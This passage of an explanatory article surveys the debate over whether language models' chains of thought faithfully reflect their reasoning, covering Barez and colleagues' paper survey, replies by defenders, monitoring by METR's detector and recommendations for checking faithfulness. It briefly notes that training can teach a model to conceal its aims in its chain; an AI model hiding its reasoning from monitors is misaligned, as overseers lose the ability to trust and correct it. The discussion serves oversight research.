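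Barez and colleagues also show that many researchers assume a chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation. They collected 1,000 recent papers (up to June 2025) whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought, and had GPT-4o classify each paper's claims. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on this assumption. The share was higher among medical papers (14 of 35) and papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37). The survey did not measure how often the assumption led to a wrong conclusion.

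### The case for using them

Defenders of chain-of-thought reasoning have several replies, some of which Barez and colleagues accept. Emmons and colleagues argue that a chain the model needs is part of its computation. A monitor can also catch bad behaviour without a complete account of how the model works, as METR's detector did with chains that never mentioned an easy clue. And a sound explanation may be useful even if the model did not follow it. For example, a doctor can check a model's diagnosis against textbook reasoning, although this could hide errors in the method the model actually used.

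Another reply is that people rationalise too, and nobody expects their stated reasons to match their thoughts perfectly. Barez and colleagues answer that people in critical professions face cross-examination and documentary checks, while users often take a model's chains of thought at face value. Training can also teach a model to conceal its aims, and researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to check chains of thought, but they don't show that unchecked ones are worthless.

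The two sides' practical recommendations are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava recommend combining several tests, and they do not claim that all chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues want to keep using chains for communication and monitoring, as long as anyone who presents one as an explanation also reports evidence that it is faithful.

How much evidence someone needs depends on what they want to learn. Someone looking for a long plan can reasonably expect to find traces of it in the chain of thought, at least while models need to write such plans out. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient's sex affects a model's diagnoses should not rely on the chain, but remove the patient's sex from the records and compare the answers, as Bürger and colleagues did.
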